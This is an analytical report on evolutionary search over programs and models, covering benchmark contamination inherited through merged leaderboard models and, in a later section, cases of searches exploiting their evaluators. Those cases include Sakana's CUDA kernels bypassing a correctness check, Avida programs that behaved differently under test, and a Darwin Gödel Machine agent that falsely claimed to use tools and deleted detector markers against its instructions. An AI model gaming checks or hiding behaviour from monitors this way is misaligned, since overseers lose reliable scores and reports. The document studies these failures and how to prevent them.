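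A replay tests whether the prompt, with its parent program and examples, tends to produce an improvement. To test a trait, an engineer would have to edit it out of the programs in the prompt and compare the results. EvoReplay can also remove components from a finished program, which would be the champion half of the two-by-two design, but Pelleriti and colleagues report no results from doing so.

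#### Retuning one program

They tested how much of a run's progress could come from better numerical settings. They picked 36 programs from the middle of runs and asked a language model to identify up to eight adjustable constants in each. An optimiser then tried 24 combinations of values without changing the rest of the code. The score improved for 22 programs, stayed the same for 8 and fell for 6.

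The retuned program matched or beat the run's final best in 13 of the 15 cases where the two were compared. On one version of the Heilbronn problem, the search had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while a retuned program from the same run reached 0.886. In the 13 cases, later structural changes were therefore not needed to reach the final score.

The later structural changes may still have been useful. The experiment tested the earlier program with both original and retuned constants, but tested the final program only with its original constants, leaving one cell of the two-by-two design empty. If retuning the final program raised its score on the Heilbronn problem to 0.95, the later structure would have some value.

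#### Lines that come back

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the search added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. In one case, the search deleted a setting of 0.99992, restored it within five iterations, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. According to the paper's appendix, the 30% figure also counts comments, spacing and lines that differ from the deleted ones only in their numbers, so the share of identical code may be lower.

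The final code therefore doesn't show whether a line survived selection for 80 iterations or the language model just wrote it again after a deletion. In the Price equation, a returning line adds to the transmission term. Deletions and returns let an engineer compare a program with and without a line, but other edits usually happen in the same step, so she would still have to change that line alone to learn its effect.

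#### Scoring on the private contest tests

The programming contests have public tests, which the searches used, and private tests, which the organiser used for the real ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored the record-setting programs of each run on the private tests. In nine cases, the last program had a lower private score than the first, although its public score was higher. The paper gives the total as 30 cases, but its detailed table has results for 35, so the share is between 26% and 30%.

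Six of the nine drops were under 70 rating points, and some were too small to be meaningful. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Three private scores rose by more than 1,600 points, and most of the rest barely moved. On one contest OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, so the contest alone did not determine the outcome.

Re-scoring a whole chain of programs is more informative than re-scoring only the last one. If the public and private scores start to diverge at a particular edit, the engineer can undo that edit in the final program and see whether the private score recovers.

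### Traits spread through the weights

An engineer may not be able to remove a habit such as restating the question before answering, because many weights contribute to it and most of them do other things too. The final population may also contain no model without the trait to compare against. In the two experiments whose family trees Jaderberg and colleagues plotted, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent. The engineer therefore has to create a model for comparison, and each way of doing so leaves something uncontrolled.

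She can start several runs from the same saved ancestor with different random seeds. If the runs that never acquire the habit score as well as those that do, the habit is not necessary for the gain. The *E. coli* experiment allows the same comparison. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that after 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, and typical pairs of populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. Only half of the populations had evolved higher mutation rates and only one could feed on citrate, so most of the gain needed neither trait.

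Sibling runs are less informative when the siblings with the habit score higher. Nobody assigned the habit at random, so whatever produced it, such as a lucky early discovery, may also have produced the higher score. If every sibling acquires the habit, there are none without it to compare against.

Restarting from several saved models in the lineage could show when a habit became likely to appear, but not whether it helps. Leon and colleagues describe earlier experiments of this kind, in which researchers revived frozen bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again. Citrate use rarely returned. It never returned in strains from before generation 20,000, and it returned more often in strains from close to when it first evolved.

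The engineer can assign the trait at random by retraining models with and without it. She could delete the restated question from a copy of the champion's answers, then fine-tune one set of models on the edited answers and another on the originals. But the edited answers are also shorter, and a model that writes less before answering may do worse for that reason alone. A third set, trained on answers that replace the restated question with another sentence of the same length, would help to separate the effect of restating from the effect of length. Without such controls, the experiment measures the effect of the training data rather than the effect of the habit.

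Retraining may also remove only part of the habit. Suppose training on the edited answers reduces restating from 100% of responses to 20%, and accuracy falls by 0.8 points. If the training affected accuracy only through the habit, which is hard to check, and each restatement helps equally, removing the habit completely would lower accuracy by 0.8/0.8 = 1 point.

A partial merge replaces some of the champion's weights with the ancestor's. The engineer might restore one block of layers at a time and look for a block whose replacement stops the restating. She could also blend the two models,

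θ = (1 − λ) θ_ancestor + λ θ_champion,

and raise λ from 0 to 1 in small steps. If accuracy reaches the champion's level while the habit is still rare, the gain does not depend on the habit. If the two rise together, the result is ambiguous, because every other difference between the models is changing at the same time.

The champion's layers have also adapted to one another, so replacing a block may lower accuracy even if the habit was useless, because the old block no longer fits its neighbours. The engineer can estimate this damage by replacing other blocks of the same size whose removal leaves the habit intact. If those replacements lower accuracy by 3 points on average and the one that removes the habit lowers it by 3.2, she has little evidence that the habit matters. If it lowers accuracy by 9 points, something in that block matters, though it may not be the habit.

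## Public leaderboards and the spread of contaminated models

The engineer in these examples owns every model in her population and can rerun any of them. A similar population developed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but no one person owned all of it. From 2023 the site ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which put submitted models through the same tests and ranked them by average score. Developers downloaded top-ranked models, fine-tuned them or merged them with one another, and submitted the results. The average score acted as fitness in an unplanned search.

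According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the leaderboard evaluated more than 7,500 models in about a year. Some models near the top had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* noted in 2024 that merged models had come to dominate the leaderboard, and Minut and colleagues put them at about 30% of its models in 2025.

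The first version of the leaderboard averaged scores on six public tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths). Contamination with any of them would raise a model's score and lead more people to copy the model.

### Marcoroni-7B-v3 and its descendants

In 2024, a user called rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* (2024), warned that one suspect model had spread through much of the leaderboard. Marcoroni-7B-v3 has about 7 billion parameters. Its developers, AIDC-ai-business, made it by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. People in the discussion traced a line of descent through it:

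1. una-cybertron-7b-v2, by a developer called fblgit
2. MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, a merge that included it
3. Marcoroni-7B-v3, a DPO version of that merge
4. Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1
5. Marcoro14-7B-slerp, by Maxime Labonne
6. distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp
7. Labonne's Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B

Other branches led to mindy-7b, two merges called "supermario", and LeoScorpius-7B, an ancestor of the popular trinity-v1 and go-bruins models. One participant thought hundreds of models might be contaminated if all the suspicions were correct.

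The evidence was strongest for TruthfulQA. *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* reported that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained TruthfulQA prompts. Nectar labels the source of each item, so anyone could confirm this for that dataset. In *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, the model's developers listed Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback among their three sources. They said they had removed possible duplicates and used only part of the data, but did not say whether that part included the TruthfulQA prompts.

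Marcoroni also scored 5 points higher on TruthfulQA than its parent. A participant called this impossible without contamination, but then suggested that fine-tuning a merged model might make it rely less on falsehoods learned in its original training. LeoScorpius gained about as much, from 63.95 to 68.83, after DPO on Nectar. This is consistent with contamination, but nobody in these discussions reported training the same model on Nectar without the TruthfulQA prompts.

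A Hugging Face maintainer tested models named in the Nectar discussion and found contamination on at least TruthfulQA. The list included LeoScorpius and trinity-v1 but not yet Marcoroni. Because LeoScorpius had been trained directly on Nectar, a positive result could not show what contamination it had inherited.

The GSM8K allegation had less support. One participant ran a detection tool on trinity-v1 and got a score of 0.95, above the 0.9 threshold at which another had suggested checking a model by hand. But trinity-v1 also descended from MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling by a route that bypassed Marcoroni, so a leak could have entered through that model. The name MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling also suggests training on MetaMath, a collection of maths problems, and training on similar problems can raise a GSM8K score without any leak.

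The maintainers declined to flag Marcoroni "without more proof". The model then disappeared from the site and the maintainers marked its results as deleted, but its descendants remained. Labonne wrote that all of these models, including his own, should carry a flag, and that he was "embarrassed" to have unknowingly spread contaminated models. He had begun rebuilding his merges from other models. Labonne trusted the traced lineage, so his statement is not independent evidence that Marcoroni had trained on test questions.

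Clémentine Fourrier, a maintainer, replied that the underlying problem was metadata. The leaderboard already required a description and a licence for each model, but she knew of no good way to make developers declare their fine-tuning data or parent models. Maintainers also had to investigate every report individually, which took time away from other work on the leaderboard.

### Gains on other tests

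The developer fblgit objected that a few leaked maths problems could not add two points on ARC. He argued that the models had really improved, that flagging them would mean flagging the top 50, and that the leaderboard should replace GSM8K instead. The suspected models were derived from his own, so he had an interest in the outcome, but others agreed with part of his case. Labonne said the merges seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models. Some users of go-bruins found it the best small model they had tried for dialogue or humour.

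In *Turdus*, Hromada (2024) deliberately trained a model by DPO on about 1,200 modified Winogrande prompts to test whether contamination with one benchmark can raise scores on others. The table compares the model with its parent on the other five benchmarks.

| Test | Parent | Turdus |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 |
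| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 |
| Average | 72.05 | 72.25 |

The ARC score rose by almost exactly the two points in fblgit's example. Hromada leaked Winogrande and not GSM8K, so the result doesn't directly refute the objection, but it shows that a gain on ARC doesn't rule out contamination with another test. ARC may have risen because Winogrande, ARC and HellaSwag are all scored by which of several completions the model rates most likely, and DPO trains the model to rank completions. The score on GSM8K, which requires a worked solution, fell by three points. The experiment was a single training run without a control, and the parent model may already have been contaminated.

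Hromada disclosed the contamination on the model's page. His more heavily contaminated version, *UDKai_Garrulus*, became the first 7B model to average above 75% on the leaderboard. Other developers merged both models despite the disclosure. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7B model then scoring above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated, and listed several merges of merges. The maintainers flagged them. The source of the leak is certain here, unlike in the Marcoroni case.

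In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard with harder ones. It said that some of the old tests had become too easy for models, that some contained errors, and that GSM8K and TruthfulQA had ended up in fine-tuning data. Some models with high GSM8K scores scored almost zero on the new test of difficult competition maths. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the new problems were also much harder and required a strict answer format, and chat training sometimes lowered scores by making models too wordy.

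In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had been retired and pointed readers to specialised ones run by the community. The site introduced Community Evals in February 2026. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), each benchmark can now host its own leaderboard and collect results from model pages, with a record of every change. This record makes reported scores easier to check, but a reproducible score can still result from test data leaking into training.

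### How a merge passes on a leak

Many merging methods work with task vectors. A task vector τ is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the base model it started from. A merge adds some proportion λ of each vector to the base:

θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

If fine-tuning taught one parent the answer to a test question, that parent's task vector includes the weight changes that store the answer, along with those that produce any useful skills.

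Suppose the base model slightly prefers a wrong answer to some leaked question, by a margin of 1 unit, and the leak shifts the margin by 5 units towards the right answer. If the effect is proportional to λ, the merged model's margin is

−1 + 5λ.

An equal merge with a clean model (λ = 0.5) has a margin of 1.5 and still answers correctly. Merging that model equally with another clean one lowers both λ and the margin to 0.25, and the answer is still correct. A third such merge lowers λ to 0.125, and the answer is wrong again. But if the partner in each merge also descends from the contaminated model, the leak may not weaken at all. Developers who merged the leaders with one another were likely to choose such partners. Real networks are not exactly linear, so the number of merges a leak survives will vary.

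Some methods alter the task vectors before adding them. DARE, which *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* uses, sets a random fraction p of each vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. On average, this leaves every entry's contribution unchanged and so does not filter out a leak.

A developer who checks only her own training data will miss contamination inherited from other models. A merge has no training data to check, and a clean fine-tuning set doesn't show that the starting weights were clean. In the Nectar discussion, participants stopped suspecting the model SOLAR after learning that it was trained on a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts. That check rules out one source of contamination, but it could not have cleared a model built on Marcoroni.

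Merging is also less reliable than the leaderboard made it look. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested six merging methods on four base models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each and sixteen benchmarks. Only the simplest method, which adds task vectors unaltered, reliably improved performance. The others typically gave no notable gain over the base model. Developers on the leaderboard chose strong parents and could submit many attempts, so their merges may have done better than those in the study. But selecting the best-scoring of many attempts also tends to overstate how good it is, an effect called the winner's curse. The study measured benchmark performance and did not track whether a leak or any other trait passed from parent to merge.

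### A split that shares its source

Planned searches can have the same problem even when they keep selection and test items apart. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* combined a Japanese language model with models trained for maths in English. During the search, the researchers scored merges on 1,069 problems from the GSM8K test set, which they had translated into Japanese. They tested the result on the other 250 problems, using the Japanese translations in the multilingual benchmark MGSM.

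The search and test sets share no problems, so the search could not overfit the 250 test problems directly. But both sets come from one public English test. Suppose a fifth of that test had leaked into a parent's training data, raising its accuracy on those problems from 40% to 90%. A merge that inherited this higher accuracy would gain about 10 points on each set. The overstatement would be zero, even though the whole gain came from the leak.

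This is a weakness of the split, not evidence that any parent had seen the problems. When Minut and colleagues repeated the general approach with 100 selection problems, their merged model solved 42% of the Japanese problems, while its best parent solved 24%. The merged model could clearly do something that neither parent could do alone. Merging might have combined Japanese with real mathematical skill, or it might have let the model recognise a leaked English problem in translation. New problems written in Japanese would distinguish these explanations. The original merge also did well on Japanese tests that the search had not used. This is some evidence of a wider improvement, but Turdus shows that leaks can have wider effects too.

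### Choosing which variant to publish

On Chatbot Arena, users enter new questions, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the site let a few providers test many variants in private and publish only the best. Meta tested as many as 27 variants in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

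Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Fresh votes after publication would gradually remove that error if the site discarded the earlier votes, but not an advantage that came from suiting Arena voters' tastes.

Providers also had unequal chances to learn those tastes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% between them. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment measures how much such data can help on Arena-style prompts, but not how much of it any provider used.

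The model on a leaderboard may also differ from the one people can download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's organisers as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organisers then added the public version to the leaderboard. Developers who chose Llama 4 because of the earlier rating would not have got the traits that earned it.

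Several of the study's researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The study's main recommendations are to publish every variant's score and to cap how many variants a provider can test at once, for example at three. Knowing how many variants a provider tried would let readers estimate how much of the best score is due to luck.

### Giving every model the same preparation

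A model can gain an advantage by training on the same kind of task as the test, even if it never sees a test question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard such training as legitimate or at least unavoidable, and propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

They evaluated 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. To compare models with similar training budgets, they fitted the equation

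A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point where performance starts to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, and fitted the equation again.

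To check the method, they gave some of the older models extra training themselves and compared them with the same models without it. They then applied the equal training to both groups. The table gives the gaps between the groups in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Test | Gap before equal training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
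| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. An engineer looking for traits common to the newer models might have credited a design feature with an advantage that came mostly from practice.

Another experiment suggests that leaked questions were not the main cause. ARC and HellaSwag normally score each possible answer separately, and newer models had an advantage of about 1 point or less in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as a list of lettered options, as in MMLU, the advantage grew to 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. With MMLU's answers scored separately, the advantage on that benchmark almost vanished. Models that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats.

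Training all models the same way does not erase memorised answers, so a model that had seen the GSM8K test itself could keep some advantage. For the same reason, the method cannot show that a model like Marcoroni is uncontaminated. It estimates how well models would do after the same preparation, so someone who plans to use a model unchanged still needs its unadjusted benchmark score.

### Testing a suspect family

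Ancestry records show where to start looking for contamination. Hugging Face lets developers name the model that theirs came from, and at the time of the early discussions the maintainers were working on a version of this feature for merges. The detection tool they used also needed a reference model to compare with the suspect. With a complete family tree, a team could test a few widely used ancestors instead of hundreds of descendants, and look for the earliest one with signs of a leak. But the records are reliable only if developers label their models honestly. On the later leaderboard, fblgit complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that developers were submitting merges as ordinary models. A team also can't test an ancestor that has disappeared, as Marcoroni has.

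Newly written questions provide a direct test of whether a score generalises. A participant in the Marcoroni discussion proposed keeping a matching set of questions that nobody ever publishes. Because the new questions may be harder, the team should compare the suspect's drop with that of clean models. For example:

| Model | Public questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
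| Clean model | 66% | 65% | 1 point |

The suspect model's score dropped 8 points more than the clean model's. With 1,319 public questions, as in GSM8K, and 500 new ones, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points if the models' errors are independent. The result is suggestive, but the team would want more questions or several unrelated clean models. If the new questions also differ in style, the extra drop may reflect practice with the old style rather than leaked answers.

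Paraphrased questions take less work to write. Changing a maths problem's wording tests whether the model depends on the exact text, and changing its numbers tests whether it has memorised the answer. A model that trained on many paraphrases may pass the first test, so the second is more informative. A team should again include clean models, because some new numbers will make the arithmetic harder.

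A team could isolate the effect of the leak by comparing contaminated and clean siblings. It could start from one clean model, fine-tune some copies on Nectar and others on Nectar with the TruthfulQA prompts replaced by similar ones, and then merge each copy with the same partner in the same proportions. The difference between siblings would estimate the effect of the leak, and the difference between their merges would show how much of it passes on. This is an intervention on the trait, and it can require little compute at this scale. The DPO run that produced Garrulus took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

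A leaderboard's existing records cannot replace such an experiment, however many models they contain. If 50 models descend from one ancestor and their scores have a correlation of 0.9 because of it, they carry about as much information about the average as

50 / (1 + 49 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

independent models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allowed for this by treating each model family as a single group when they calculated standard errors. Grouping gives a more honest error bar, but it does not reveal why a family did well. Developers may even copy a model for reasons unrelated to its score. One participant in the Marcoroni discussion pointed out that many people were building on Labonne's models because he had written such good course materials.

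## Reported cases of populations exploiting their evaluator

A program that exploits a flaw in its evaluator may do none of the task and still outscore every program that does it, whereas a contaminated model at least gives correct answers to the questions it has seen. In an evolutionary search, the exploiting program also becomes a parent, so a single flaw can affect the whole population.

### How one exploit takes over

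*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes searches for the best way to pack 26 circles into a square. The best valid packings have radii that add up to about 2.636, but some programs scored more than ten billion. The software kept up to five programs in each of five groups, called islands. It chose parents from the top fifth of an island 70% of the time and from the rest of that island 30%.

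The top fifth of an island's five programs is a single program, so an exploit with an impossible score is the parent of 70% of the island's new programs from the start. If children keep the exploit and each new one replaces a program without it, the exploit also spreads into the lower ranks and takes over the island after about five new programs, on average. Every 50 programs, the software also copies each island's leaders to the neighbouring islands, so the exploit can reach all five islands within 200 programs, and a run produces several hundred.

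A program that legitimately improves its packing from 2.60 to 2.63 cannot compete with one that scores ten billion through an exploit. Among the exploiting programs, a mutation that breaks the packing routine does not lower the score, because the score no longer depends on the packing. A milder exploit does less damage. If a checker ignores tiny overlaps, every packing can gain about the same small amount, so better packings still score higher and the search keeps making real progress.

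### Organisms that stopped replicating during tests

Researchers in artificial life had swapped such stories for years before Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. One comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. To keep the programs from evolving faster replication, he had his software measure each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and remove the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

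Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped replicating when they received those inputs passed the test, then replicated quickly in the main population. He changed the test inputs to match the normal ones, but then programs spread by randomly using their faster method only some of the time. A program that uses it half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population itself and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

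The first fix removed one difference between the test and normal conditions, and selection then favoured programs that passed by luck. However realistic the test is, some of these programs will always pass if it samples their behaviour only once.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its processors. An evolutionary search then rewrote the kernels, requiring each one to produce the right output and using its speed as its fitness. Sakana AI claimed that the system translated more than 90% of operations successfully and made about 75% of them faster than PyTorch's own versions.

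Outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the website Hackster, quotes the company's later statement that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

The tasks came from the public benchmark KernelBench. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common exploits, such as code that calls an existing library to do the work, or a kernel that the program contains but never runs. The lab has since changed the tasks and the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged about 40 of the 250 tasks problematic. Some had inefficient PyTorch code as the baseline, and others had outputs so small that rounding error could hide a wrong answer.

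Exploits are hard to distinguish from good optimisations here. If a task includes an operation that never affects the result, a kernel that skips it is both faster and correct. The shortcut is useful to an engineer who needs exactly that calculation, but it is not evidence that the system writes fast kernels in general.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the company's later work. A revised system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, or 1.49 times without the flawed tasks. Some exploits had produced false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A minority of tasks can account for most of an average like this. For example, if 40 of the 200 tasks were flawed, their average speed-up would have been 9.7 times.

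Lange and colleagues then built a benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions, measures speed in several ways, and includes tasks from real applications. The new system achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on this benchmark. The search still optimised speed for one input size. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on other sizes, while those for a more complex block of layers kept their advantage. The loss is ordinary overfitting to the selection set, which a correct checker does not prevent.

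*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still compares newer kernels with the original archive of about 30,000, using 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

There was good reason to expect exploits among the fastest kernels. The archive averages about 120 kernels per task. If 1% of kernels were exploits, independently of one another, and every exploit beat every honest kernel, the fastest kernel would be an exploit on about 70% of tasks.

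### Simulators and an agent's own logs

Tests that need fewer resources have similar flaws. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four exploits found when using evolutionary program search on ten problems in computer systems research, most of which were scored in simulators.

| Intended task | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Spread the work of a model's specialised parts, called experts, evenly over processors | Gave zero weight to 97% of the experts |
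| Place models on processors cheaply without exceeding their memory | Removed the memory limit and carried on past the resulting error |
| Send data to several clouds at low cost | Left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90% |
| Improve how a team of agents works together | Bypassed a stage of the evaluation |

In the first case, Cheng and colleagues added a rule that every expert must have at least one working copy. The program had scored very well on their measure of load balance, but they had not thought to require that the experts do any work. The cloud task is Cloudcast, whose evaluator also accepted the false prices in later runs by Oved and colleagues.

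The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied evolutionary search to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they had not. The researchers tried to evolve this behavior away by scoring agents with a detector that relied on special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and the detector reported success. The researchers discovered this from the recorded history of code changes. Inspecting the detector's code would not have exposed the exploit, because the agent had not changed it.

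### Mathematicians who kept rewriting the objective

These cases come from developers testing their own systems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months, running more than 2,300 experiments between them. The study team, all at Google DeepMind, interviewed the mathematicians and analysed their discussions and experiment records.

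Exploits were a frequent problem with AlphaEvolve. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another described a program that created a new type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but in this case the function relied on the list that the program had supplied.

The mathematicians rarely read the code, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They looked at the score's progress and at pictures of the mathematical objects the programs produced. They typically launched a short exploratory run, watched for signs of trouble, changed the problem or the score, and started again. One participant's records show a series of short runs on one problem before the first run that lasted several days.

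Some of these changes were meant to help the search. In one discussion, a user wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance, so the user and the AlphaEvolve team considered partial credit for cutting most of the edges. The user pointed out that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. They discussed a heavy penalty for missed edges, which would guide the search while still favouring complete solutions.

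Partial credit makes a search easier but gives it more ways to score without finishing the task. If the penalty for each missed edge is smaller than the penalty for an extra plane, the best-scoring answer may leave edges uncut. A user could avoid this by using partial credit to choose parents and accepting only complete solutions as results.

### How often exploits occur

Case reports like these are good evidence that a failure can happen, and often of exactly how, but they cannot show how often it happens because nobody reports all the uneventful runs alongside them. Twenty published exploits could be 40% of 50 exploits or 4% of 500.

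Striking cases are more likely to be published. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from several areas of machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. The cases were chosen because they were surprising and instructive, and the paper notes that most such stories circulate informally. Exploits are also easier to notice when the score is implausible. An engineer will investigate a kernel that is 100 times faster than expected, but may accept one that gains 3% by the same trick.

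Counts within a complete set of runs are more useful, but few exist and they measure different things. In 18% of Oved and colleagues' 120 runs on PRISM, the top-scoring program failed a later check. In the circle-packing searches, a reviewer flagged between 0% and 16.6% of individual programs, depending on the model and set-up. Neither figure would apply to a different evaluator.

Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how many of their 2,300 experiments produced exploits. Inspecting a random sample of 200 would give an estimate, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points if 20% of the sample produced exploits.

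### Checking candidates before they become parents

The circle-packing searches used Vesper, a system in which a second agent reviews each scored program and bars any exploit it finds from becoming a parent. The experiments varied the review, access to a database of past attempts, and which of two models wrote the programs. Each condition had the same token budget and two runs. The review always used the smaller model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini.

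| Model | Past attempts | Programs per run: review / no review | Flagged | Best valid score: review / no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | 338 / 452 | 7.8% | 2.63599 / 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | 568 / 742 | 16.6% | 2.63110 / 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | 101 / 110 | 0% | 2.62721 / 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 87 / 90 | 0% | 2.61232 / 2.63598 |

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* credits the review with better results for the larger model, but the best valid scores do not support this. With the review, the best valid score was the same in one comparison and lower in the other. The review also used tokens that would otherwise have gone to the search, and the larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with the review than without it.

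This does not show that the review is useless, because several runs came so close to the best known packing that any benefit would be hard to see. The runs without review also produced scores above ten billion, which the researchers excluded afterwards by ignoring any score above 3. That rule works when the true maximum is roughly known, but it would miss an exploit that added only a thousandth to the score.

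The flagging rates suggest that the stronger model wrote more exploits, but two models and one task are weak evidence of a general trend. Nobody measured the reviewer's error rate. The reviewer might be worse at recognising exploits written by a copy of itself, which would make the 0% too low.

Even a good reviewer can fail over a long run, because one missed exploit may be enough. If a run produces 26 exploits, the average number flagged in the first row, and the reviewer catches each with 95% probability, it will catch all of them only 26% of the time. A team could add a more careful review whenever a program sets a new record, since records are rare and a successful exploit will usually set one.

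Automatic tests can also limit which programs become parents. ShinkaEvolve, for instance, selects parents only from programs that pass its correctness tests. A program can still pass by exploiting a flaw in those tests. Excluding every failed program can also discard useful code. On a database problem, Cheng and colleagues repaired a program that had timed out after 600 seconds, and the repaired version, which took 2.6 seconds, became the best of the run. Similarly, when a program with an exploit also contains useful code, a team can remove the exploit, score the program again, and make the corrected version eligible for selection.

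### Restricting what the search can edit

A search can exploit an evaluator by changing something the evaluator relies on. Lehman and colleagues describe an automatic program-repair system whose tests compared a program's output with a stored correct answer. The system evolved a program that deleted the stored answer.

Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits to the parts of a program that the user has marked as editable. Two of the exploits they report, the missing memory limit and the omitted data, occurred when OpenEvolve could rewrite whole files. Edits confined to the marked parts cannot delete a memory limit set outside them.

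Cheng and colleagues say that whole-file rewrites made exploits significantly more frequent and subtler, but they give no counts, so this claim rests on their experience. A fair test would run whole-file rewrites and small edits on the same tasks with the same budget, then have someone inspect the programs without knowing which kind of edit had produced them. Small edits limit how far a new program can differ from its parent, which may prevent some real discoveries. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest allowing larger rewrites when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that does not need to change.

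Limiting which code the search can edit cannot stop a program from returning a misleading answer. The program that ignored 97% of the experts could have done so from within the part marked as editable, and the list with a false length passed an evaluation function that the search could not edit. The evaluator needs to recompute whatever it can from plain data. In circle packing, it can accept only the centres and radii as ordinary numbers and calculate the overlaps and the sum of the radii itself.

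### Combining signals and comparing candidates

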